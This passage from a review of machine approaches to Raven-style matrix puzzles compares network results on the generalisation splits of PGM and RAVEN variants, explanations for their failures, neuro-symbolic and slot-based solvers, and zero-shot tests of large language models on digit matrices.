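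Benny and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern within a single design. They trained MRNet on every split with and without two changes to its loss. One change gives the right answer as much weight as the seven wrong ones together, and the other trains each resolution separately. On the neutral split, where the test puzzles are familiar, the changes raised accuracy by 18 points, from 75.2% to 93.4%. On the held-out splits, where they are unfamiliar, the biggest gain was 3.1 points. Accuracy rose from 19.0% to 19.2% on extrapolation and stayed at 16.9% on shape-colour.

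NCD has the best extrapolation score in the survey, although its neutral score is lower than WReN's. Perhaps a network trained without the right answers fits the training puzzles less closely and so loses less accuracy when the puzzles change. NCD still gets three out of four extrapolation puzzles wrong, and the survey has no scores for it on the other five held-out splits.

### Which splits are hard, and how few networks have tried them all

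Of the 32 methods in the survey, only 9 have a score on every PGM split, and 15 have a score on the neutral split alone. Those nine come from four networks (WReN, MRNet, SCL and MXGNet), some trained in several ways. Małkiński and Mańdziuk worry that researchers aren't using PGM as intended. In their view, the neutral split measures whether a network understands what a matrix puzzle is, and the other splits measure whether it can generalise.

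They sort the splits into three groups by difficulty. The table below gives the average, lowest and highest test scores of the nine methods:

| Group | Split | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Neutral | 80.0% | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| Middle | Interpolation | 65.2% | 54.1% | 84.6% |
| Middle | Held-out triple pairs | 59.8% | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| Middle | Held-out attribute pairs | 52.2% | 27.2% | 79.6% |
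| Hardest | Held-out triples | 23.1% | 19.0% | 30.8% |
| Hardest | Extrapolation | 18.4% | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Hardest | Held-out line-type | 17.4% | 14.1% | 30.1% |
| Hardest | Held-out shape-colour | 13.9% | 12.5% | 16.9% |

In the middle group, the best methods do quite well, and all of them trained with rule labels. SCL scored 40.8% on held-out attribute pairs without labels and 79.6% with them, so networks can learn to combine familiar rules in new ways with enough help in training. In the hardest group, labels help as little as they did for WReN, and no method gets a third of the answers right.

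MXGNet has the best average over all eight splits (47.3%, with labels). It treats the panels as points in a graph and learns which groups of panels to compare. It learned to compare rows and columns, which its designers had not specified. Its score of 84.6% on interpolation raises that average a lot, but it scored 18.4% on extrapolation, no better than the others.

### The encoder explanation

Barrett and colleagues suspected that networks fail to extrapolate because the encoder, the part that turns images into vectors, can't distinguish values that were absent from its training data.

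MLRN's development shows that encoders can lose information, at least on the neutral split. Magnitude Encoding raised accuracy on colour by 22 points, so the later parts of the network could handle colour rules once they received the colour information. The same encoding might even make extrapolation harder. If the training puzzles contain only dark shapes, the numbers that peak at light greys mostly respond to the background, and the weights attached to them are barely trained to distinguish light shapes. Jahrens and Martinetz suspect that the encoder fits its training images too closely.

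Even if an encoder measured new values correctly, the relation network might well mishandle them, because its inputs could be far outside the range it was trained on. Wu and colleagues found a neuron in SCL whose output falls steadily with the size of a shape, roughly as 5 − 2.5 × size, where sizes are whole numbers from 0. For sizes 0 to 5, its output runs from 5 down to −7.5. If a network trained only on those sizes were tested on size 9, the neuron would output −17.5 if it continued along the same line. An extrapolation score alone doesn't show whether the relation network mishandled such a number or the encoder failed to measure the size.

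Rescaling each panel's vector relative to the other panels in the same puzzle may help networks handle out-of-range numbers. A network can then work out "one step more than its neighbours" however large the numbers are. The survey cites research by Webb and colleagues as evidence that networks can extrapolate in puzzles designed for that purpose. Małkiński and Mańdziuk later cautioned that such specialised puzzles may favour networks with the idea of extrapolation built in.

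Unseen values can't explain the failure on shape-colour, because shapes of every grey can appear in that split's training puzzles. The encoder might instead have learned to discard the colours as distractions. Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, skipped the shape-colour and line-type splits for this sort of reason, saying that they test how well a network extracts features from images more than how well it combines rules. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

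### The separate-rules explanation

The other main explanation is that networks learn each relation separately for each attribute, so they cannot apply a familiar relation to a new attribute.

Gondal and colleagues designed their network, Neural Interpreters, to avoid this. It has a set of small modules, called functions, and a routing mechanism that assigns inputs to them, so the network can reuse a function wherever it fits. The design worked on an artificial logic task. After learning 20 formulas, the network could learn ten new ones almost as well by changing mainly the routing as by changing all its weights. It explained 98.6% of the variation in the results with the first method and 99.5% with the second. On PGM, it scored 77.0% on the neutral split and 20.0% on held-out triples. On extrapolation, it scored 91.8% on the validation puzzles and 19.4% on the test puzzles.

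SCL is a better test of this explanation because its relation network uses the same weights for every attribute. Wu and colleagues made nine versions of I-RAVEN. Each left one combination of relation and attribute, such as a progression in colour, out of training and included it in every test puzzle. SCL averaged 90.0% on the missing combinations, about two points below its score on familiar ones, while CoPINet averaged 34.7%. SCL had apparently learned relations that it could apply to a new attribute.

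Yet SCL scored only 27.0% on PGM's held-out triples, a seemingly similar test. One difference is that an I-RAVEN puzzle has at least four rules and its answers differ in only three attributes, so a solver can narrow down the answers considerably without the missing rule. Most PGM puzzles have a single rule, and a solver that misses it has few other clues. PGM also withholds seven triples at once and adds distractors. SCL's design also doesn't completely prevent it from learning separate rules for different attributes. Its last network receives the 400 results in a fixed order, so it can learn to ignore results from the numbers that track shape colour.

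### A-I-RAVEN: familiar values under new rules

*A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) provides the most useful evidence on the two explanations. In each of A-I-RAVEN's four main splits, one attribute stays constant along every row of the training puzzles. In the test puzzles, that attribute follows a progression, arithmetic or distribution-of-three-values rule. The training puzzles include all three rules, but only on other attributes.

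This makes the encoder explanation much less likely. The splits don't withhold any range of values. The network also can't ignore the attribute in training, because some wrong answers are wrong only in that attribute.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 networks three times each, with the same settings for all of them. Here are the average scores of six:

| Network | I-RAVEN | Position | Colour | Size | Type |
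|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 90.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% | 54.3% | 44.3% |
| PredRNet | 88.8% | 73.7% | 59.4% | 47.5% | 40.2% |
| MRNet | 86.7% | 62.6% | 33.6% | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| SCL | 83.4% | 76.7% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 49.5% |
| CoPINet | 43.2% | 41.3% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| WReN | 18.4% | 17.3% | 16.9% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

(DRNet processes the panels in two parallel streams, and PredRNet learns by reducing the errors in its own predictions.)

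MRNet and SCL do about equally well on I-RAVEN, but when size follows new rules, MRNet scores 20.6% and SCL 65.6%. Unlike MRNet, SCL has a shared relation network. The two also differ in other ways, but the 45-point gap is what one would expect if MRNet tied its rules to particular attributes much more than SCL did.

SCL's scores are less impressive than they look. In the Center layout, the answers differ only in type, size and colour, so a solver that worked out size and colour and then guessed the type would be right half the time. All 13 networks scored below 50% on the type split. The comparison is rough because the scores are averages over seven layouts, but SCL's 49.5% could include very little success with the new rules. The position scores are probably inflated too, since position can't change in four of the seven layouts and test puzzles in those layouts would contain nothing new.

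MRNet's 19.4% on type is far below that standard. Perhaps it learned in training that shapes in a row must match, and so rejected correct answers that broke this rule. The rule would be reasonable to learn from 42,000 puzzles in which it always held, and a person who had practised on them might make the same mistake at first.

Three further splits test whether networks do better if they have seen the attribute change during training. In each split, colour follows a single rule in the training puzzles (progression, arithmetic or distribution of three values) and the other rules in the test. DRNet scored 72.8%, 66.7% and 63.2% respectively, compared with 70.0% when colour was constant in training. Training on one colour rule therefore seems to help little with the others, although each split tests a different mix of rules. In the last three splits, two attributes follow new rules at once, and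 the best score on any of them is 40.8%.

SCL did much better in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where each attribute followed several relations in training and only one was missing. This suggests that a network must be trained on an attribute with several relations before it can apply a new one to that attribute. The comparison isn't exact, because the training settings also differed. SCL scored 83.4% on I-RAVEN with Małkiński and Mańdziuk's common settings, nearly 12 points less than Wu and colleagues reported with their own.

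The companion benchmark, I-RAVEN-Mesh, adds between one and 12 lines to each panel, along the edges of a 2×2 grid. The number or position of the lines follows its own rule. At least one wrong answer differs from the right one only in these lines, so a solver can't ignore them. The benchmark is meant to measure how many Mesh puzzles a network already trained on I-RAVEN needs to learn to handle the lines. Among networks trained from scratch on 42,000 Mesh puzzles, RelBase did best, with 84.9%. SCL scored 80.9%, but PredRNet fell from 88.8% on I-RAVEN to 59.2%. These scores measure learning on familiar puzzles, since the training and test puzzles both contain the lines.

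### Harder wrong answers

Song and Yuan (2024), in *D4C*, attribute this failure to the wrong answer choices in the puzzles. A network trained on these puzzles learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, and if the wrong ones are too easy to reject, it can succeed with a loose version of the rule. For example, if every wrong answer in a puzzle were darker than the panel before it, the network could learn "lighter" when the rule was "exactly one step lighter".

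They support this by examining their own network, Lico-Net, which computes a representation of the rules from each matrix. When they gave it 20 RAVEN puzzles with identical rules, the representations matched within each puzzle but not from one puzzle to another. So even on familiar puzzles, the network had no common representation of the same rule, possibly because finding the answer only requires the rows of a single matrix to agree.

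Song and Yuan's remedy is a second network that generates difficult wrong answers, as feature vectors rather than images. It trains in alternation with Lico-Net and is trained to produce wrong answers that Lico-Net will score highly. With five of these added to every puzzle, Lico-Net's accuracy rose from 97.9% to 99.0% on PGM's neutral split, beating MLRN, and to 99.7% on I-RAVEN, beating SCL's 95.0%.

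On the unfamiliar puzzles it made very little difference:

| Split | Lico-Net | With harder wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| Held-out triples | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Held-out line-type | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Extrapolation | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.8% | 13.6% |

Poorly designed wrong answers may well explain some errors on familiar puzzles, but these results give little reason to think they explain the failure on unfamiliar ones. NCD still scores higher than Lico-Net on extrapolation (24.9%), as does MRNet on shape-colour (16.9%). *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) still counts the gap between familiar and unfamiliar puzzles among the field's central problems, though it relies on the survey for its PGM evidence.

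### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The A-I-RAVEN results support the separate-rules explanation in cases where a rule applies to a new attribute. They provide no evidence about extrapolation, where the values are new, and on PGM's shape-colour split the encoder may still be discarding the colours.

One way to find out whether the encoder causes the failure is to read the attribute values directly from it. Wu and colleagues did this for SCL on I-RAVEN by fitting a linear map from the encoder's internal numbers to the true type, size and colour of each shape. The map recovered the values 99.4% of the time in the Center layout and 79.8% of the time in 3×3Grid. To test extrapolation, one would train SCL on dark shapes and check whether the same map also gives the right values for light ones. If it does, the failure comes from somewhere other than the encoder. This experiment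 would need newly generated puzzles because PGM doesn't label the attributes of individual shapes, which is also why Wu and colleagues chose I-RAVEN.

Another way to test whether the encoder is at fault is to replace it with one from a network trained on the neutral split, which has had to use every grey and every attribute. The new encoder's weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains on a held-out split. If the encoder was the problem, accuracy on extrapolation should rise towards the level of interpolation, and accuracy on shape-colour should rise well above chance. If the scores don't change, the fault lies in the later parts of the network, either because they have tied the rules to particular attributes or because they can't handle numbers outside the range they trained on.

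Steenbrugge and colleagues came close to this experiment when they gave WReN a separately trained encoder. It added less than six points on held-out triples, which suggests that the encoder is a small part of the problem there. The survey lists no scores for that network on extrapolation or shape-colour, the two splits where testing a better encoder would be most informative.

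## Systems that separate seeing objects from inferring rules

One response to these failures is to split the solver in two. One part turns each panel into a list of objects and their attributes, and the other infers the rules from that list without access to the image. If the second part works only with relations such as "the same size" or "one shade lighter", a rule it applies to circles should also work for stars. FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN, the programs from 1990, divided the work this way, except that people wrote the lists. Newer systems use a neural network to produce them. In some of these systems, the designers specify the attributes and rules in advance. In others, the network learns both, and the designers only restrict what the reasoning part can use.

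### PrAE: inferring a rule from uncertain attributes

Several of the researchers behind CoPINet later built PrAE (Probabilistic Abduction and Execution), described in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021). They wrote the attributes and rules into the system. A small network scans each panel region by region. For each region, it estimates the probability that a shape is present and, if one is, the probability of each type, size and colour. PrAE combines these into probabilities for the whole panel, including how many shapes it contains.

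Suppose the network is sure of the number of shapes in every context panel except two:

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 1 (70%) or 2 (30%) | 3 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 3 (90%) or 2 (10%) | ? |

For each rule $r$ on its list, PrAE adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fill the eight context panels that obey the rule:

$$P(r) \propto \sum_{(v_1,\dots,v_8)\ \text{obeying}\ r}\ \prod_{i=1}^{8} P(\text{panel } i \text{ has value } v_i)$$

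Addition fits the second row only if its first panel has one shape, which has a probability of 0.7. Either reading of the third row could begin an addition, so addition's total stays at 0.7. A progression needs two shapes at the start of the second row (0.3) and three in the middle of the third (0.9), which gives 0.27. No other rule on the list fits. Dividing each total by their sum, 0.97, gives a probability of 72% for addition and 28% for progression.

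PrAE then applies the more likely rule to the third row. Addition gives a 90% probability of five shapes and a 10% probability of four. After doing the same for the other attributes, PrAE picks the answer panel whose probabilities are closest to its prediction. It makes the prediction without using the answers, so it can't use RAVEN's shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE and nine other networks only on the 6,000 training puzzles of the 2×2Grid layout and then tested them on all seven layouts. These are some of the results on I-RAVEN:

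| Layout | PrAE | SRAN | CoPINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2Grid (used in training) | 85.4% | 38.3% | 31.1% |
| Up-Down | 97.4% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Left-Right | 96.3% | 29.6% | 20.6% |
| Center | 90.5% | 37.6% | 24.5% |
| Out-InCenter | 63.5% | 21.2% | 19.0% |
| Out-InGrid | 60.7% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| 3×3Grid | 45.6% | 29.3% | 25.4% |

PrAE leads by a very wide margin, but it didn't have to transfer any rules, because the same four rules govern every layout and all four are built into it. It only had to transfer its ability to recognise shapes, and most of its errors are errors of perception. Shapes inside other shapes look different from the ones it trained on. In 3×3Grid, small uncertainties also multiply. If a network assigns a 95% probability to each shape's colour, the probability that all the colours are right is 81% for four shapes but only 63% for nine.

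PrAE learned to recognise the attributes without labels on individual shapes, but it needed rule labels because its vision network did not begin to learn when trained on the correct answers alone.

### NVSA: the same reasoning with vectors

Adding up every possibility is slow because a 3×3 grid can hold shapes in 511 arrangements, so a distribution of three arrangements can occur in about 265 million ways. PrAE therefore limits its search. When Michael Hersche and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich removed the limits and gave PrAE the true attributes, its reasoning part took 10.7 days to process 2,000 puzzles. Their own system, NVSA, took 63 minutes, as they report in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*.

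NVSA represents the number $n$ as a long vector, $e^n$, where $e$ is a random vector and a special form of multiplication, called binding ($\odot$), takes the place of the ordinary kind. Binding the vectors for 1 and 3 gives the vector for 4, so it does the work of addition. An uncertain number is a weighted sum of vectors. For the second row of the example above,

$$(0.7\,e^1 + 0.3\,e^2) \odot e^3 = 0.7\,e^4 + 0.3\,e^5$$

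The third panel of that row has four shapes. The similarity between the result and $e^4$ is about 0.7, the same figure that PrAE computed by listing the possibilities. For the distribution-of-three rule, NVSA binds all the values in a row. Their order doesn't affect the product, so two rows with the same three values give the same vector.

NVSA scored 88.1% on I-RAVEN and averaged 68.3% on PGM's neutral split. MRNet also averaged 68.3% on that split when Hersche and colleagues trained it five times with its published code. MRNet's published score is 93.4%, so at least some of the high scores on PGM seem hard to reproduce.

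### An algebraic solver with no training in reasoning

Xu, Vaidya and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning*, built a solver whose reasoning part needs no training. It represents each possible attribute value as a variable and each shape as a product of variables, so a black square is $x_{\text{black}}x_{\text{square}}$. The solver looks for what panels have in common by breaking these expressions into components, much as factorising 12 and 18 shows that both are divisible by 6. For example, a panel with a black square and a panel with a black circle share the component "black".

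Four modules search each row for patterns. One looks for values that stay the same, another for a set of values that recurs from row to row, a third for steps along an ordered list, and the last for sums and differences. These four kinds of pattern correspond closely to RAVEN's four rules. The solver chooses the answer that gives the three rows the most patterns in common.

Xu and colleagues' solver scored 93.2% on I-RAVEN. They compare this with PrAE's average of 77.0%, but PrAE had trained on a single layout and without labelled shapes. Only the reasoning part of their solver works without training on the puzzles, although they liken the solver to a gifted child who needs no practice. The four object detectors that supply its input trained on 4,200 I-RAVEN puzzles (67,200 panels), with labels for every shape.

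Running the solver also revealed I-RAVEN puzzles with more than one defensible answer. In one of them, the first two rows both contain a circle, a hexagon and a pentagon, in that order. The generator used a progression in which each shape has one side fewer than the last, counting the circle as having one more side than the hexagon. The same rows also fit a distribution of three. If the third row starts with a hexagon and a pentagon, progression gives a square and distribution of three gives a circle. Both were among the answer choices, and the solver scored them equally. The generator's list of rules narrows down the possible explanations, as it did for the circle puzzle, but doesn't always leave only one.

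### What the designers supply

| | PrAE | NVSA | Algebraic solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | 69 variables for five attributes |
| Rules | Logical formulas | Vector operations | Four pattern modules |
| Training labels | Right answers and rules | Right answers and rules | Type, size, colour and position of every shape |
| Training puzzles | 6,000 from one layout | 6,000 per layout, with a separate network for each, after training on photographs | 4,200 from all seven layouts |

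All three systems have RAVEN's list of rules, or something very close to it, so their scores mainly measure how well they recognize attributes in the images. NVSA's reasoning part solved 96.9% of the puzzles even in 3×3Grid when it was given the true attributes instead of images.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the images. The algebraic solver scored lowest on Out-InGrid, at 74.7%. Its detectors found nearly all shapes of most sizes but only about 82% of those in the two smallest sizes. Hersche and colleagues discovered that RAVEN sometimes draws the inner squares of this layout identically even though their recorded sizes differ by one step, so no solver could tell them apart.

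Hersche and colleagues also tested NVSA on combinations of rule and attribute that they had left out of training, such as a progression in colour. On the nine combinations that Wu and colleagues had used for SCL, NVSA averaged 95.9% and SCL 90.0%. That lead seems small, given that SCL had to learn its relations from puzzles, whereas NVSA has every rule built in for every attribute, including the combination missing from training. NVSA's weakest scores, around 80%, were all on progressions and arithmetic. Hersche and colleagues suggest that the network needs examples of these rules to learn the attribute values properly, which would mean that the training puzzles improve NVSA's perception rather than its reasoning.

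Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PrAE needs strong prior knowledge and that an ideal system would work out the rules itself. According to Eren and colleagues, a later system, ALANS, infers the rules algebraically and needs no rule labels, and the system in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) learns them within a framework like NVSA's.

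### Learning to find objects

A network can also learn to pick out objects without a list of attributes. The usual method is slot attention, from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is a vector that should come to describe one object. The process works like this:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of locations, each with its own vector.
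2. A fixed number of slots, $K$, start out as random vectors.
3. At every location, the slots compete for a share of the attention. If $k_i$ is a vector computed from location $i$ and $q_j$ one computed from slot $j$, both of length $D$, the slot's share is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_j/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{k_i \cdot q_l/\sqrt{D}}}$$

4. Each slot updates itself with an average of the locations, weighted by its shares.
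5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a few times, typically three.

The slots' shares of each location add up to one, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Suppose there are two slots, and at a location on a circle the first slot's match score, which is used as an exponent, is 2 higher than the second's. The first slot's share of that location is then $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. The update makes the first slot resemble the circle more, so its share grows in the next round.

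Researchers train the slots with a decoder that has to redraw the image from them. This requires only images, not labels. They still have to choose the number of slots in advance, a limitation that *MetaSlot* (2025) and other recent work try to overcome.

### Slot Abstractors: reasoning restricted to relations

A network with slots can still learn rules that hold only for particular objects. To prevent this, Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, add a "relational bottleneck", which lets the reasoning part of the network use only the relations between objects. ESBN, the network that learned one rule from 36 puzzles, has a similar restriction.

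Slot Abstractors split each slot into two vectors, one for what the object looks like ($z$) and one for where it is. The reasoning part keeps a vector, $s$, for each object, which starts as the object's position. It updates these vectors with a modified form of attention:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(zW_q)(zW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right) s\,W_v$$

The appearance vectors are used only in the softmax, which compares objects and sets how strongly they are linked. The information passed along the links comes from $s$. If two matching circles became two matching stars, the link between them could stay the same, in which case the later layers would receive the same input. Several such comparisons run in parallel, each with its own learned weights, so one can compare sizes while another compares greys. Further layers can compare the relations themselves.

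Mondal and colleagues tested these parts on simpler tasks that train the network on 5 symbols and test it on puzzles made from 95 others. Slot Abstractors scored 95.2% on the distribution-of-three task, but only 43.9% with ordinary attention, which passes on the objects' appearance. So the restriction to relations helps a rule carry over to new objects.

A PGM matrix can contain up to 144 objects (16 in each of nine panels). An earlier slot-based network, OCRA, couldn't train on PGM even one puzzle at a time, because it makes a separate vector for each of about 20,000 pairs of slots and then compares those vectors with one another. Slot Abstractors need far less memory, and Mondal and colleagues tested them on all eight splits, without rule labels:

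| Split | Slot Abstractor | WReN | Best other network in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91.5% | 62.6% | 98.2% (STSN) |
| Interpolation | 91.6% | 64.4% | 78.5% (STSN) |
| Held-out triple pairs | 78.3% | 41.9% | 67.8% (PredRNet) |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 63.3% | 27.2% | 63.4% (PredRNet) |
| Extrapolation | 39.3% | 17.2% | 29.0% (ARII) |
| Held-out triples | 20.4% | 19.0% | 32.1% (ARII) |
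| Held-out line-type | 16.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% (MRNet) |
| Held-out shape-colour | 14.3% | 12.5% | 16.9% (MRNet) |

(STSN combines slot attention with an ordinary Transformer. Each Slot Abstractor score comes from a single trained network.)

Slot Abstractors improve most where the test has new values, in interpolation and extrapolation, and where it has new pairs of rules. On the three splits where a relation governs an attribute in a way the network has never seen, they do about as badly as WReN. This is less surprising given that the restriction hides what the objects look like, but the network still has to learn to compare sizes and greys separately. A network that has learned to spot a progression in size therefore may not spot one in grey. SCL addresses this problem more directly by passing every attribute through the same relation network.

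The extrapolation score tests only the reasoning part of the system on unfamiliar values. Mondal and colleagues trained the slots to redraw images from the neutral split, which contains every grey and every size, and then froze them. When they trained the reasoning part on dark shapes and tested it on light ones, the vision part's training had already included light shapes.

This set-up is very close to the experiment proposed above to test whether the encoder causes the failures on PGM's hardest splits. With an encoder that had seen every value, accuracy on extrapolation reached 39.3%, far below the 91.6% on interpolation. A poor encoder may therefore explain part of the failure, but the reasoning part of the network probably causes much of the rest. The shape-colour result is stronger evidence that the later parts of the network are at fault. A frozen encoder can't learn to discard the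 greys as distractions, yet accuracy was only 14.3%, and the later parts could have learned to ignore the greys. But the encoder could still be to blame, because one trained to redraw images may lose small, pale shapes, as Steenbrugge and colleagues found with theirs.

Slot Abstractors also do better than STSN with fewer puzzles. With 20% of the neutral training set, or 240,000 puzzles, they scored 71.3% and STSN scored 53.4%. With the full set, STSN was ahead, 98.2% to 91.5%. This would make sense if the restriction supplies something that STSN has to learn from examples, but also stops the network from using some information that helps on familiar puzzles. The 20% counts only the puzzles with answers, though, and the slots had already trained on images from the whole set.

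### SLOT-DWN: comparing objects bit by bit

In November 2026, Eren and colleagues introduced SLOT-DWN, which keeps the slots and replaces the rest of the network with look-up tables. (DWN stands for differentiable weightless network.)

1. A frozen slot module finds the objects. The program drops unused slots and puts the others in reading order.
2. It converts each of a slot's 64 numbers into five bits, which record how many of five thresholds the number exceeds. A number above the first three becomes 11100, and one above the first four becomes 11110, so similar values differ in few bits.
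3. For every pair of objects, a small table takes the first bit of both, another table takes the second bit of both, and so on. Each table has four entries, one for each combination of two bits, and returns a single bit. A table that returns 1 for 00 and 11 and 0 for the others detects that two bits match.
4. Another layer of tables combines the results, and the score of an answer is the number of ones at the end.

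Training sets the tables' contents, but Eren and colleagues fixed the wiring in step 3, so each table can only compare one feature of two objects. Two copies of an unfamiliar shape still match, even if its pattern of bits is also unfamiliar.

A new odd-one-out task tested how well the system learns from few examples. In the easy version, each of three panels contains one shape, and the solver has to find the rotated shape. In the hard version, each panel contains two shapes.

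| Network | Easy, 100 examples | Easy, 1,000 | Hard, 100 | Hard, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT-DWN | 92.6% | 97.9% | 77.5% | 93.9% |
| GAMR | 79.2% | 97.6% | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| OCRA | 56.5% | 90.7% | 43.5% | 93.7% |
| Slot Abstractor | 34.8% | 92.5% | 34.0% | 93.6% |

With 100 examples, Slot Abstractors do little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Some of the gap between them and SLOT-DWN may exist because Eren and colleagues searched for good settings for SLOT-DWN but ran the other networks with settings chosen for earlier tasks. GAMR's results also cast some doubt on the idea that slots are what makes learning efficient. GAMR has an attention mechanism but no slots, and it did best on the hard task with 100 examples.

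The more relevant test uses 3×3 matrices like Raven's. Each panel contains one object, and the rules govern its shape, size, grey or rotation along a row, a column or a diagonal. The networks trained on 5,000 puzzles made from simple shapes such as triangles and rectangles. Eren and colleagues then tested them on new puzzles with the same shapes and on puzzles with unfamiliar ones, such as stars and the suits of playing cards:

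| Network | One rule, familiar shapes | One rule, new shapes | Three rules, familiar shapes | Three rules, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Abstractor | 99.5% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 78.3% |
| OCRA | 98.3% | 87.5% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% | 83.8% | 80.3% | 70.4% |
| GAMR | 83.7% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 66.1% |

SLOT-DWN loses about ten points on new shapes whether there is one rule or three. Slot Abstractors do better throughout. Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing pairs of objects one feature at a time makes it hard to combine several rules, a problem similar to WReN's.

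The SLOT-DWN paper presents the results as a trade-off between accuracy and computation, since SLOT-DWN's reasoning part needs about 400 times fewer operations than that of a Slot Abstractor. But both systems must also find the objects, which takes far more computation than reasoning about them, so the saving for the whole system is about 2%.

Even the test with new shapes is fairly mild compared with PGM's harder splits, because the sizes, greys and rotations, and the rules that govern them, are the same as in training. Eren and colleagues did not test SLOT-DWN on PGM or RAVEN. It would need changes first, because once trained it works only for a fixed number of objects, whereas a PGM panel can have from 0 to 16.

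### Less data, or data from elsewhere

SLOT-DWN trained on 5,000 puzzles, very few next to PGM's 1.2 million, but most of its training data was separate images. For the matrices, its slot module first trained on 150,000 images of the training shapes scattered over a 3×3 grid. It trained for 500,000 steps of 64 images each, or 32 million images counting repeats. These images had no labels or answers and are easy to generate.

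Mondal and colleagues defend this kind of pretraining by arguing that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task either. That is fair, but people learn to see from the world at large, whereas the slots were trained on images made with the same shapes, greys and sizes as the puzzles. The pretraining therefore prepared them for exactly the kinds of objects the puzzles contain.

The designers' contribution is harder to measure than the number of images, but a control by Eren and colleagues gives some idea of its size. They trained a simple classifier to tell from SLOT-DWN's internal bits whether a rule ran along a row, a column or a diagonal. The classifier was right 67.5% of the time using the objects' own bits and 80.7% using the bits after the first layer of comparisons. When the comparison tables were filled with random entries, it was still right 75.9% of the time, so the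 wiring alone accounted for almost two thirds of the improvement. Training mattered more in the next layer, where accuracy was 86.4% with trained tables and 71.4% with random ones.

So built-in structure reduces the number of puzzles a network needs, as the 20% experiment on PGM also shows. But the more specific the structure is to the test, the less a high score shows about reasoning. PrAE, NVSA and the algebraic solver contain the rules that define the right answers, and the ability to infer those rules is most of what the test is meant to measure. Designing a network to compare objects instead of memorising them builds in much less of the solution. Comparing objects would help with almost any puzzle about relations, and the network still has to learn the progressions and XORs. By Chollet's standard, both kinds of structure count as prior knowledge, but a high score is much more impressive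 when the network has had to learn the rules.

A stronger case would combine that general kind of structure with vision learned from something other than the puzzles. Mondal and colleagues came closest when they tested the Slot Abstractor on V-PROM, a set of matrices made from photographs. They used a vision network already trained on a large collection of images, and the Slot Abstractor scored 67.7%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier network. But they also trained the slots on V-PROM's own images, adjusted them further during the reasoning task, and used about 139,000 training puzzles.

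## General-purpose AI models tested without special training on the puzzles

Almost every solver so far trained on puzzles from the same generator as its test. A general-purpose large language model such as GPT-4 instead learns to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing, and a vision-language model also learns from images. In zero-shot testing, researchers give such a model a matrix puzzle and a short instruction, but no training puzzles. People normally take the test without training puzzles too.

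For general-purpose models, the number of training puzzles doesn't show how much practice a solver has had. The base version of GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the web. Some of that text may well have come from puzzle sites, test-preparation guides or papers about Raven's test, and outsiders can't measure how much. They also can't make a held-out split like PGM's, because they don't control which rules appeared in the training data.

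### Matrices made of digits

GPT-3 could not process images, so Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote matrices as text. Their Digit Matrices have digits where Raven's have shapes, as in this example:

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 5 | 3 5 | 4 5 |
| Row 2 | 4 1 | 5 1 | 6 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 8 | 2 8 | ? |

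The left digit goes up by one along each row and the right digit stays the same, so the answer is 3 8. The puzzles combine up to three rules (constant, progression or distribution of three), and a separate group uses a single logical rule (OR, AND or XOR).

GPT-3 did better on average than 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, though the best student got every puzzle right. GPT-3's odds of being right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.88 times the students' when both wrote the answer, and 6.27 times when both chose from a list. If the students got 70% right, odds 1.88 times as high would mean GPT-3 got 81%. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse on progressions than on the other rules, but their accuracy across all puzzle subtypes correlated at only 0.39.

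Webb and colleagues point out that the model does not have to interpret images, because it receives the puzzles as digits. GPT-3 was much like FAIRAVEN in this respect, since FAIRAVEN worked from descriptions written by people, but nobody had programmed the rules into GPT-3.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked whether this skill survives small changes to the puzzles. In one version the blank could be in any cell, and in another, symbols replaced the digits. About 300 people and two later models had to write their answers:

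| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

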